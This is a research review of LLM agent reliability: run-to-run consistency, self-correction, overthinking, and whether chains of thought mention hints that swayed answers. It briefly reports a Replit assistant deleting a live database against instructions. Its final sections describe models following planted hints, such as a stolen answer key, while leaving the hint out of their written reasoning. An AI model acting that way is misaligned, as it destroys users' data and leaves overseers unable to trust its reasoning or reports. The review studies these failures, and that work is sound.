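GPT-5.4's results also depended on the harness. In a minimal harness that only let the model run shell commands, its pass@1 was 38.00%, more than five points lower than in OpenAI's harness, but its pass^3 was almost unchanged at 28.9%. OpenAI's harness seems to have helped with tasks the model could already complete some of the time, without making many of them dependable. The 95% intervals on the pass@1 scores extend about three points either side, so this may not hold on another set of tasks.

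Part of the drop on SWE Atlas may come from grading errors. A language model judges each answer against a checklist, and the answer must pass every item. Checklists for the questions about codebases average more than ten items. If the judge were right 99% of the time on each item, a perfect answer would still fail a ten-item checklist about one time in ten. Raghavendra and colleagues validated their judge, but even a good judge can make scores vary between runs when the answers are equally good.

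Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, repeated 108 tasks from Agents' Last Exam five times with each of five agents. They sorted the scores into three bands (pass, partial or fail) and left out runs that failed for technical reasons, such as a crashed server. Depending on the agent, 18% to 46% of the tasks changed bands between runs.

This kind of count depends on how many times an evaluator repeats the task. A model with a 90% chance of passing will have mixed results about 41% of the time in five runs, but only 18% of the time in two. A task also counts as stable if the agent fails it every time. The range of 18% to 46% is therefore a weak measure of how often a user would get a bad result, but it does show that a single run is poor evidence about any one task.

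Sediqin and colleagues also examined runs that had already passed. They checked whether the grader would give the same verdict again, whether the agent had computed its answer, whether it had described its work truthfully and whether the result was stable. Only 19 of 84 passes (22.6%) met all four conditions. On Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line, 42.2% of 180 passes did, and instability was the main reason the others did not. Any set of passes is likely to show some instability, because it includes lucky runs on tasks that the agent usually fails.

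### Easy questions, asked in four ways

These benchmarks use difficult tasks, so occasional failures are unsurprising. On 24 November 2026, Google released a benchmark of questions that most people can answer easily. The benchmark, described in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), has 544 prompts in 136 families of four. Each family consists of one question and three close variants. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

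The top five of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single attempt. All five scored 100% on the measure that requires at least one correct answer in a family. They averaged 85.8% on the measure that requires consistent success across a family, and the best reached 92.4%. The gap between the two measures ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points across all 18 models.

For the best models, small, independent chances of error explain much of this gap. If four independent answers each have a 96% to 98% chance of being right, all four will be right 85% to 92% of the time. The top five models' results range from 80.5% to 92.4%. Their mistakes seem to be spread fairly widely across the families, unlike Opus 5's failures on Thinkingbox, which recur on the same tasks. Such scattered mistakes may annoy a user more than a larger but predictable weakness, because there is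 no clear kind of question to avoid.

Images are a partial exception. Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of the wrong answers to errors in visual perception. Letting the models reason for longer helped far less on these tasks than on text and symbols, probably because more reasoning can't correct a detail that the model misread in the picture. A model that miscounts the steaming mugs may still reason well from the wrong count, so the benchmark is weaker evidence of unreliable reasoning than the headline results suggest.

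Kelly and colleagues also kept an easy starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts, and they wanted failures that people would find absurd. Because of this selection, a model's error rate on everyday questions should be lower than its error rate here. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* says that leading models made significant progress on the benchmark in the six months before its release. The announcement also invites the public to submit everyday questions that current models still get wrong, so future versions will probably be just as selective.

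### Whether reliability has risen with accuracy

Models have clearly become more accurate, but they could have done so without becoming more predictable. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested this by borrowing ideas from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers treat reliability as separate from average performance. They define twelve measures in four groups:

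- Consistency covers whether repeated runs have the same outcome, take similar actions and use similar amounts of time and money.
- Robustness compares accuracy under normal conditions with accuracy after a tool fails, the format of the data changes or someone rewords the instructions.
- Predictability covers whether the agent's stated confidence matches how often it succeeds.
- Safety covers how often the agent breaks a rule and how much harm results.

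The overall score averages the first three groups. Safety is kept separate because a good average can hide a rare disaster. One of their examples of a real failure is an assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database after being told not to.

Rabanser and colleagues applied these measures to 15 models on two benchmarks. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose noticeably but overall reliability improved only slightly. Models from different leading developers had similar scores, which suggests no company had found a solution the others lacked.

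How worrying this is depends on what the measures reward. The one for outcomes is

C = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs that succeed on a task. C is 1 for a task that the agent always passes or always fails, and 0 for one that it passes half the time. If a newer model passes half its attempts at a task that the old one always failed, its accuracy rises and its consistency on that task falls from 1 to 0. Progress on hard tasks usually goes through such a stage, so a measure like this can stay flat or even fall while a model becomes more useful.

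Rabanser and colleagues intend their measures to accompany accuracy. Read alone, the measures can rate a very poor model as highly as a good one, as the Thinkingbox results show. Applying the formula for C to the standard errors that Li and colleagues report gives GPT-6 Astra a value of about 0.86. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model that passes fewer than 6% of its attempts, gets the same value because it fails so regularly.

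The robustness measures have a different weakness. For rewording, the score is the accuracy with the new wording divided by the accuracy with the old, capped at 1. If an agent fails ten tasks that it used to pass and passes ten that it used to fail, its accuracy is unchanged and it gets a perfect score. Humanity's First Exam avoids this problem because its stricter measure tracks each family of questions across its variants.

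Thinkingbox also offers some evidence that the newest models are more consistent, at least in their outcomes. By the same calculation, C was about 0.63 for GPT-5.4 and 0.62 for GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 0.86 for GPT-6 Astra. Astra was less accurate than the other two, so part of its consistency comes from failing the same tasks every time. Anthropic's models are a better example because their accuracy and consistency both rose. Between Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 5, pass@1 rose from 32% to 66.5% and C rose from about 0.78 to 0.85.

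Training on the task itself also helped. Li and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3.8-27B on Thinkingbox workflows, with a reward that depended only on whether the attempt passed. Its pass@1 rose from 51.70% to 60.78%, and C rose from about 0.49 to 0.62. The improvement may not carry over to other kinds of work, but it suggests that training can reduce inconsistency and that inconsistency is not a fixed consequence of drawing tokens at random.

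### Differences that don't matter

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) separates the variation between repeated runs that leads to failure from the variation that doesn't. Six models, from GPT-4o mini to Claude Sonnet 4, each attempted 19 office tasks ten times. One such task was to find an email and schedule a meeting with its sender. The simulated tools always returned the same result for the same request, so all the variation came from the models.

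The models' final messages to the user were word-for-word identical in fewer than 5% of comparisons. Their choice of tools was much more consistent, averaging 0.87 on a scale where 1 means every run used the same tools in the same order. The details they gave the tools, such as search terms and dates, were in between, at 0.69.

Agents completed the task correctly 90.2% of the time when they used nearly the same sequence of tools on every run, compared with 61.2% when the sequence varied more. Differences in the details of the tool calls had no significant relationship with success. For example, searching for "Alice" or "alice" finds the same person, but skipping the search usually makes the task fail.

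This makes two-thirds of Rabanser and colleagues' consistency score harder to interpret, because that share measures how similar an agent's actions and costs are across runs. Similar actions matter to an auditor reviewing how the agent reached its decisions, and steady costs matter to whoever pays for it, but a customer who wants a correct refund has little reason to care about either. Rabanser and colleagues accept that similar actions may be undesirable in creative work and suggest leaving that part of the score out where it doesn't apply.

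Yagubyan's conclusion that varied details are harmless is probably too general. He tested old models on only 19 tasks, and the grading already allowed for differences in phrasing. In Thinkingbox, an agent can use the right tool on the wrong customer's record, which is an error of detail with serious consequences.

His results also show that inconsistency depends partly on the request. Four of the tasks were deliberately vague, such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow." The details that models gave the tools matched less closely on these tasks than on the clear ones, at 0.52 compared with 0.72, and the sequence of tools varied more. A model might look up the attendees in one run and collect recent emails about each meeting in another. Either could be what the user wanted, so comparing the two runs doesn't show which was better.

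## Whether models find and repair their own mistakes

A mistake does little harm if the model fixes it before anyone relies on the result. To do that, the model has to notice that something is wrong, find the faulty step, and correct it. It may suspect an answer without knowing which step is at fault, or find the faulty step and replace it with a new error.

Models can find and repair their own mistakes much more easily with outside help. An agent that runs its code and gets an error message doesn't have to notice the problem on its own. Intrinsic self-correction means finding and repairing an error without such a signal. Experiments can blur this distinction, because when a researcher asks a model to revise only its wrong answers, the request itself is a signal that the answer is wrong.

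### When a second look helps

Suppose a model gets a share *a* of its answers right and then reviews all of them. The repair rate *r* is the share of wrong answers that the review makes right, and the spoiling rate *h* is the share of right answers that it makes wrong. The new accuracy counts the right answers that survived and the wrong ones that the review repaired:

a′ = a(1 − h) + (1 − a)r

The review gains (1 − a)r and loses ah, so it helps only if

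r / h > a / (1 − a)

If a model with 90% accuracy reviews its answers, repairing 30% of the wrong ones and spoiling 4% of the right ones, its accuracy falls slightly, to 0.9 × 0.96 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.894. To improve accuracy, the review would have to be more than 9 times as likely to repair a wrong answer as to spoil a right one, but this ratio, r/h, is only 7.5. The same review would raise a model's accuracy from 50% to 63%. For a model that starts at 99%, the ratio would have to exceed 99.

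*Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) splits each rate into two factors. The repair rate is the chance of flagging a wrong answer times the chance of fixing it once flagged. The spoiling rate is the chance of flagging a right answer times the chance of making it wrong when redoing it. In the example above, the reviewer might flag 60% of wrong answers and 8% of right ones, and half of its rewrites might change whether the answer is right. Out of 1,000 answers, it would flag 60 wrong ones and repair 30 of them, and flag 72 right ones and spoil 36. Most of its flags would be false alarms because there are nine times as many right answers as wrong ones, even though it is far more likely to flag a wrong answer than a right one.

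If both rates stay the same from round to round, repeated reviews move accuracy towards r/(r + h), which is about 88% in this example. Accuracy therefore falls if it starts at 90% and rises if it starts at 50%. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) works through the special case where a review never makes a correct answer wrong, so accuracy approaches 100%. In practice the rates probably change, since the errors that survive several rounds are the hardest for the model to fix.

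One real case comes close to the worked example. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026), the reasoning model Phi-4-reasoning-plus initially solved 1,220 of 1,319 school word problems. Its revisions fixed 27 of the 99 wrong answers but made 31 correct answers wrong, leaving 1,216 correct. The ratio r/h was about 10.7, below the 12.3 needed to break even. A loss of four answers could easily be chance, and the experiment gave the model only 1,024 tokens for reasoning. The result is therefore better evidence that repairs and damage can cancel out than that review harms this model.

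The formula also applies to single steps in a long task. At 99% accuracy per step, a model has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without an error. If it reviews every step, corrects half the errors and makes one correct step in 1,000 wrong, its error rate falls from 1% to about 0.6%, and it has an even chance of completing about 115 steps. If it makes one correct step in 200 wrong, the gain almost disappears.

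### Asking a model to check its answer

In the best-known negative result, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang and colleagues found that models often failed to improve on reasoning tasks without outside feedback. Critics also pointed out that some earlier gains depended on researchers using the answer key to ask for revisions only when the first answer was wrong. Under that procedure the score can't fall, because the model never revises a correct answer.

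Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, got better results with newer models. Each model answered a question, then revised its answer after seeing both again, without tools or feedback. On two of the hardest benchmarks, the models wrote a critique before revising. The tasks include SAT, which asks for true or false values that make a long logical formula true; BBEH, a collection of difficult reasoning puzzles; and multiple-choice questions from HLE, a test of expert knowledge. The repair rate below is the share of initially wrong answers that became right, and the spoiling rate is the share of initially right answers that became wrong, both calculated from the changes reported in the paper.

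| Model and task | Accuracy before | Repair rate | Spoiling rate | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, SAT | 75.6% | 74% | 0% | 93.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH multiple choice | 35.0% | 20% | 38% | 34.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, BBEH other questions | 80.9% | 9% | 0.5% | 82.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, HLE | 34.2% | 16% | 27% | 35.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, HLE | 13.5% | 17% | 63% | 20.0% |

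SAT suits this kind of review because a solution is hard to find but easy to check by putting the model's values into the formula. DeepSeek's score on HLE rose after review even though the model changed most of its right answers to wrong ones, because it had so few right answers to lose. Some of its repairs may also be lucky guesses, since the test is multiple-choice. Gemini 3 Pro Preview's result is more encouraging. It repaired few of its errors but kept its right answers, so review still helped slightly at an accuracy of 81%.

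Within BBEH, Stav and colleagues found larger gains on the kinds of puzzle where answers are easier to verify, with a correlation of 0.65 between gain and verifiability. They used other language models to judge how verifiable each kind was, so the exact figure is uncertain. Claude Haiku 4.5 got worse at the word game Codenames, which has no single right move, because it replaced its first clue about 99% of the time, whether or not that clue was good.

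Some apparent corrections have nothing to do with reasoning. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) describes first answers that a grader can't read, for instance because the model ran out of tokens before stating a result. If a review of the answer produces a readable one, the score goes up even though the model may already have had the right answer.

### Noticing and repairing as separate abilities

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) measured separately how well models notice and repair their own mistakes, using 500 of the harder school word problems in a standard set. Li collected each model's wrong answers, then asked the model in one test to judge whether its solution was correct and in another to check the solution and fix any errors.

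| Model | Wrong answers | Noticed | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 30 | 57% | 17% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 168 | 82% | 27% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 10% | 29% |

Claude repaired nearly three times as many errors as it detected, probably because it was solving the problems again instead of finding the fault in its first attempt. GPT-3.5 detected most of its errors but repaired only a quarter of them.

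Li concludes that stronger models make fewer but "deeper" errors, which are harder to correct. The evidence for this is weak, because DeepSeek repaired five of 30 errors and the 95% interval for its rate, 6% to 35%, includes the other two models' rates. Li also writes that all three models did worse when told where they had located their errors, but DeepSeek's repairs rose from five to eight.

The study tested only wrong answers, so it doesn't measure how often review spoils right ones and can't show whether review would have raised any of the scores. But each model's accuracy and repair rate determine how many right answers it could spoil before its score fell. DeepSeek, with 94% accuracy and a repair rate of 17%, would score lower if it spoiled more than about 1% of its right answers. GPT-3.5, with 66% accuracy, could spoil nearly 14%. These models were also old when the paper appeared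 in January 2026. GPT-3.5 Turbo dates from 2023 and Claude 3 Haiku from early 2024, so the rates are little evidence about current models.

### The same error in a user's text

A model might leave an error alone because it doesn't know better, or because it doesn't use what it knows. To separate these explanations, Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put the same error in two places. In one version, a user's message contains the mistake, such as a claim that 1 + 1 is 3. In the other, the mistake appears at the start of the model's own reply, and the model continues from there. If the model corrects the user but not itself, it must have had the knowledge it needed. Tsui defines the blind spot as

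1 − (accuracy with the error in the reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

A model that recovers from 80% of the user's errors and 20% of its own would have a blind spot of 75%, because the second rate is 75% lower than the first. The average blind spot for 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%. Two commercial models had smaller but substantial blind spots, 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

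Tsui inserted these errors rather than using ones the models had made. When he took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as a user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%, which is a lower bound on the share they could have caught. The 64.5% figure shows that a model's treatment of an error depends on who seems to have made it, but it isn't an estimate of how many ordinary errors a model could fix if it tried.

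Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. In five common collections of example replies, the typical reply contains no words such as "wait" or "hold on" that signal a change of mind. In two collections of text from reasoning models, the typical example contains 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. He trained a small Llama model on 5,306 examples of reasoning with corrections, and its blind spot shrank by 76%. Almost none of those examples were about mathematics, yet the model got better at correcting mathematical errors, which suggests it learned a habit rather than new knowledge.

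Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89% on average, without any training. With reasoning switched off, Qwen3-32B recovered from about 5% of the errors in its own replies, and from 79% when "Wait" was added. With reasoning switched on, it recovered from 89%. Reasoning models generally had a very small blind spot or none.

Tsui added "Wait" only where he knew there was an error, so this wasn't fully intrinsic self-correction. A system that added it to every answer would also prompt the model to doubt its right answers, and the experiment doesn't measure how many of those the model would then get wrong. Tsui suggests an easier way to use the finding, which is to pass one model's output to another as if it came from a user.

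### What training changed

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards can teach a model to backtrack, because an attempt that recovers from a mistake and reaches the right answer earns the same reward as one with no mistakes. Developers have also trained models directly to correct themselves. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) describes one such method, SCoRe, which rewards a model over several turns for fixing its own attempts. SCoRe's developers found that training a model to imitate a fixed set of corrections works less well, because the errors in the set differ from those the model makes later and the model can settle into a single way of responding.

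The same paper trained seven open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters to flag a faulty step and replace it. Qwen2-7B-Instruct's score on a set of competition problems rose from 55.7% to 59.1%, but the newer Qwen3-8B's score rose only from 72.9% to 73.7%. One likely reason for the smaller gain is that newer models correct themselves more often before this training. Part of each gain came from an earlier training stage that taught the models to prefer good steps and involved no corrections.

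Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, counted how often models correct their own mistakes in mathematics and examined what prompts them to do so. Some corrections follow a visible contradiction, such as a failed check. Others happen when the model questions an earlier step even though nothing in the text has gone obviously wrong. The researchers used GPT-5 to identify attempts that took a wrong path, turned back and ended with the right answer.

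Six models without reasoning training each made between 10 and 44 attempts to correct themselves. Nearly all of these attempts followed a contradiction, and no model made more than nine that followed doubt alone. Four reasoning models each made between 622 and 755 attempts, and doubt alone prompted 22% to 35% of them. Attempts prompted by doubt alone matter because many errors never lead to a contradiction. For example, a model that misreads a question can do all the algebra correctly and still get the wrong answer.

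On average, only 24.4% of the doubts arose when the reasoning had gone wrong, and the larger models' doubts were no more accurate than the smaller models'. In terms of the review formula, reasoning models raise many false alarms. A false alarm uses extra tokens but doesn't reduce accuracy as long as the model rechecks the step, finds it correct and moves on. The counts include only attempts that ended with the right answer, so they can't show how often a needless doubt led a model to abandon correct reasoning.

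Kim and colleagues cut off failed attempts partway through and inserted an expression of doubt, such as "Wait, is that correct?" The models then reached the right answer in about 15% of cases. Some of these recoveries would have happened anyway, because continuing from an earlier point gives the model another chance to get the answer right. But when the cut came 90% of the way through, almost no attempts recovered without the inserted doubt, and some did with it.

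### Locating the error

Once an answer is known to be wrong, a model can start over or go back to the last good step. To go back, it must find the first bad step. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, made this easier by having the model write one complete reasoning step at a time and numbering the steps. If an answer was wrong, the model named the first faulty step, the software deleted that step and everything after it, and the model continued from there.

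The experiment covered eight open models with 3 to 120 billion parameters. The deletion removed every error in 60% to 80% of cases when the reasoning had numbered steps, compared with 30% to 45% when the model had to quote the faulty passage from running text. Models were two to four times as likely to reach the right answer when no error remained in the text they continued from. The comparison relies on three stronger models to locate the first error, and they agreed unanimously on only 51% of the numbered solutions, so the percentages are rough, though the gap between the two formats is wide.

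When the model was given an answer key showing which solutions were wrong, the method raised accuracy by 20% to 40%. Without the key, the model had to judge its own answers, and accuracy fell. Samanta and colleagues report that it corrected 6.2% of the wrong answers but changed 10.9% of the right ones to wrong. At those rates, review would help only a model that starts below about 36% accuracy. Asking for nine judgments and acting only when they were unanimous reduced the share of right answers made wrong to 6.0%, but it also reduced the share of wrong answers corrected to 3.5%.

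The models also became worse at recognising right answers as the rounds went on. Samanta and colleagues found that when a model labelled an answer wrong but couldn't find a faulty step, self-correction had turned a right answer into a wrong one 51% of the time. When the model still rejected its answer after the last permitted round, the figure was 77%. Going back to the original answer in both cases made self-correction a net benefit in most of their tests.

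### Models of late 2026

*Agent-Guided Process Verification for Mathematical Self-Correction* (2026) tests four recent models on 170 problems. In Self-Refine, one of the methods it tests, a model criticises its answer and writes a new one. This raised average accuracy from 42.2% to 50.3%, and every model improved. DeepSeek V4-Pro gained the most, from 38.8% to 51.2%, and GPT-5.6 Luna rose from 23.5% to 30.6%.

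These results are evidence against a general claim that models can't correct their own reasoning. But the problems were difficult, and the models initially got only 42.2% of them right. At that accuracy, a review helps even if it corrects wrong answers at only three-quarters of the rate at which it spoils right ones. The results don't show that the same models would gain from reviewing work they already get right 95% of the time.

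*AhaPro* (2026) is less encouraging. It uses Chinese picture puzzles to compare the answer a model first prefers with the one it finally gives. If we exclude one correction that only replaced a phrase with a closely related form of it, Gemini 3.5 Flash corrected three of 99 wrong answers and its overall score didn't change, so it must also have changed three right answers to wrong ones. Qwen 3.8 Max did better. Of 68 puzzles that it and the older Qwen 3.7 Plus both got wrong at first, it corrected ten and the older model four.

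Outside feedback still helps when available. *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026) reports accuracy gains of 1.4 to 5.6 percentage points from a program that checks a model's steps as it reasons. Accuracy rose on answers where the program found an error and hardly changed on the others.

### When longer reasoning makes answers worse

More reasoning could lower accuracy if models can spoil right answers by rechecking them. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built tasks on which it does. The simplest is a question about how many fruits you have if you have an apple and an orange, with irrelevant probabilities or computer code added to the prompt. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but as it reasoned for longer, its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% with the probabilities and to about 80% with the code. The models often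 considered the simple answer while reasoning, then returned to the irrelevant details.

Another task was to predict students' grades from their habits. Study hours were the best predictor, but when Opus 4 reasoned longer, it gave more weight to sleep and stress, which were worse predictors. Showing it a few examples of real students and their grades largely corrected this. Gema and colleagues found no such decline on standard arithmetic benchmarks, so the effect depends on the task.

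One study varied the length of reasoning by asking for more or less of it in the prompt and, separately, by sampling five answers to each question and ranking them by length. Ranking can't establish a cause, because a model may write more when it is already confused. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on the fruit questions with five distractions fell from 70% to 30% between its shortest and longest answers, but no such drop appeared when the prompt set the length. Opus 4's accuracy declined with both methods, which is better evidence that the extra reasoning caused the decline. These models date from 2025 or earlier.

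According to *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, by Marjanović and colleagues, reports that R1 tends to revisit ways of framing a problem that it has already explored, and that it does best at a moderate length of reasoning. In *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026), six models gave answers at many points in their reasoning, and their final accuracy was 5.6 to 13.4 percentage points below the highest level measured along the way. Most later steps left accuracy unchanged, though. Picking the highest of many noisy measurements also exaggerates the peak, so some of the apparent loss may not be real.

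A different statistical effect can make reasoning look harmful when it isn't. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, point out that many studies plot accuracy among the chains of thought still running at each length. Suppose a model has four chains going and three of them currently have the right answer. If two of those three finish, accuracy among the remaining chains drops from 75% to 50%, although no answer has changed. The change in accuracy between two lengths is therefore the sum of two parts:

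change among running chains = change in answers within the chains that continue + effect of other chains finishing

Zhou, Rong and Lin tested six small models on mathematics. In a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, accuracy among chains still running fell by 8.3 points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. The chains that continued improved by 8.5 points, but the departure of finished chains lowered the average by 16.8. Wherever accuracy among running chains declined, the departure of finished chains was the reason. This effect can't explain Gema and colleagues' results, because they included every question at every length.

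Zhou, Rong and Lin also measured directly how often the 1.5-billion-parameter model loses a right answer. They found 379 places in its reasoning where it already had the right answer and let it continue four times from each. Accuracy fell by 3.6 percentage points on average, and at 348 of the places the model kept the right answer all four times. Most of the losses came from a few problems. Stopping every chain at its best moment, which would require knowing the answers, would have raised accuracy by only 1.8 percentage points, or 2.5 with a larger model.

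At 90 of these points, they inserted a false statement into the model's working, which said that the model had made an error and gave a wrong answer as the correct one. When the model had to answer immediately, it was right 32% of the time. When it could continue reasoning, it was right 93.6% of the time, compared with 94.4% without the false statement. This small reasoning model nearly always recovered from an error in its working, at least on problems it had already solved, whereas the ordinary models in Tsui's experiment mostly carried on from an error in their own reply.

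## Whether the written reasoning mentions what decided the answer

Researchers who count the doubts and corrections in a chain of thought, and users who read it to check an answer, assume that the text reflects what the model is doing. Faithfulness is the degree to which a chain of thought reflects what produced the answer. It is hard to measure because nobody can simply look up what produced an answer. Researchers therefore most often test it by introducing a cause themselves and checking whether the text mentions it.

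### The hint test

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a large version of this test on multiple-choice questions with four options. It has four steps:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a sentence claiming that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. Keep the case only if the model gave a different answer at first and now gives the hinted one.
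4. Check whether the chain of thought from the second run mentions the hint.

The result is a simple share:

mention rate = (answers that moved to the hint, with a mention) / (all answers that moved to the hint)

Cases where the model ignores the hint don't count either way.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) describes one case from the same experiment, an anatomy question put to the model Step-3.5-Flash. The model's chain of thought first supported option A because the right main bronchus is wider, shorter and more vertical than the left. It then noted that the answer key gave C, and settled on C. This counts as a mention, but it would have counted as an omission if the text had contained only anatomical arguments for C.

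### Answers that would have changed anyway

A model's answer can change to the hinted option by chance. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) reports a check in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered 198 hard science questions twice without a hint. It got 52 wrong the first time and 16 of those right the second time. If the second run had included a hint pointing to the right answer, all 16 changes would have wrongly appeared to be caused by the hint.

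Some answers would move to the hinted option by chance, and a researcher can estimate how many from the answers that move to options nobody hinted at. Suppose a researcher asks 1,000 questions with four options each. After the hint, 200 answers move to the hinted option and 30 move to each of the other two. If chance spreads answers evenly, about 30 of the 200 would have moved to the hinted option without the hint. Suppose 80 of the 200 chains of thought mention the hint. The raw mention rate is 80/200, or 40%. If none of the chance cases mention the hint, the corrected rate is 80/170, or about 47%.

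METR objects that random guesses aren't always spread evenly across the options. A model that has ruled out two options will guess between the remaining two, and one of them is usually correct. This makes the correction too small when the hint always points to the right answer, as it did in the Anthropic evaluation METR was replicating. Young avoids most of this problem by picking a wrong option at random as the hint's target.

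It is safer to measure the effect of chance directly. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) asked two of its three small models each question 500 times without a hint and 500 times with each hint. The runs without a hint show how often a model picks the hinted option anyway. Another way is to hint at an answer that a model would almost never reach by accident. One hint in *CRoS* (2026), a paper on training models to reason more faithfully, gives the answer as 0.24609375.

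### Mention rates from 2023 to 2026

The test goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), by Turpin and colleagues. According to Young, they added misleading features to prompts, such as a suggestion from an authority or a pattern in the positions of the answers. These changed the models' answers, but the written explanations didn't mention them. An online essay, *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, explains that this result ruled out the simplest picture, in which the question shapes the chain of thought, which alone determines the answer.

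Those models came before reasoning models. Anthropic applied the test to two reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where the hint had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so lack of room doesn't explain the omissions.

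Young tested 12 openly released reasoning models on 498 questions with six kinds of hint. The overall mention rate was 69.7%, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice Anthropic's figure for it. The difference isn't evidence of progress, because Young used more explicit hints and a broader criterion for a mention, and the model may have changed between the two tests. Comparisons within his study are more informative. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale scored higher than the older R1, and Qwen3.5-27B, at 68.3%, scored higher than the older QwQ-32B, at 56.3%. Model size hardly predicted the rate.

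Young doesn't correct for chance, but his results allow a rough estimate. One of his six hints adds no text and only moves the target option to first place. It moved 186 of 5,976 answers to the target, or about 3%. If that many answers would have moved under every kind of hint, and none of those chains of thought mention the hint, excluding them would raise the share of changed answers whose reasoning mentions it. For hints about a stolen answer key, which changed thousands of answers, the share would rise only from 79% to 84%. For hints that the model had chosen the option in an earlier conversation, it would rise from 36% to 50%, because those hints changed far fewer answers.

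Young also cites a study of logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If other models behave similarly, tests with misleading hints overestimate how often a model mentions something that led it to the right answer, such as a benchmark solution it memorized in training.

### What counts as a mention

A person or, more often, a program judges whether each chain of thought mentions the hint. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases. A search for set phrases, such as "professor suggested", found a mention in 74.4% of them. Passing the cases without a match to a panel of three language models raised the rate to 82.6%. In the third method, Claude Sonnet 4 judged every case for signs that the hint was a reason for the answer. This gave a rate of 69.7%, the figure reported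 in *Lie to Me*.

The size of the disagreement depends on the hint:

| Hint | Cases | Phrase search and panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| An answer in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The answer the grader expects | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| A stolen answer key | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% |

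Depending on the method, models mention a professor's opinion almost always or only about half the time. Young measures agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for the fact that two methods will sometimes agree by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

For the professor hints, the two methods in the table agreed on 56.5% of cases, but chance alone would produce 53.7% agreement, so κ is 0.06. For the grader hints, κ is 0.42, which is only moderate.

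Much of the disagreement comes from chains of thought that mention the professor's choice of B, then work through the chemistry and conclude that B is right. The phrase search counts these as mentions, while Sonnet classifies the argument as independent and the hint as not a reason for the answer. Young considers both readings defensible. But B is wrong, and the model had chosen a different answer before it saw the hint. Except where the answer changed by chance, the hint caused the change, so presenting B as the result of independent analysis is misleading even if the text mentions the professor. Sonnet's stricter method is better for judging whether an explanation is accurate, while the phrase search is enough for someone who only wants a warning that a hint was present. The judge in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) separates mentioning a hint from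 relying on it by using three labels: not mentioned, mentioned, and used as a reason.

The method can also change which model looks best. Qwen3.5-27B came first of the 12 with the phrase search and panel, at 98.9%, but seventh with Sonnet, at 68.3%. OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. These results contradict the description in *Lie to Me* of the relative rankings as stable across the two methods. The rank correlation is 0.67, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.90. Seed-1.6-Flash was last under both methods and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale was first or second, so the top and bottom of the ranking are more reliable than the middle. Young had no human labels to show which method was more accurate. Mention rates from studies that used different methods can't be compared.

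### The reasoning text and the final answer

A reasoning model produces a chain of thought and a final answer, and many users read only the answer. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young took 10,506 cases where the model had given the hinted wrong answer and searched both texts for words related to the hint. Such words appeared only in the chain of thought in 55.4% of cases, in both texts in 32.4%, only in the final answer in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%.

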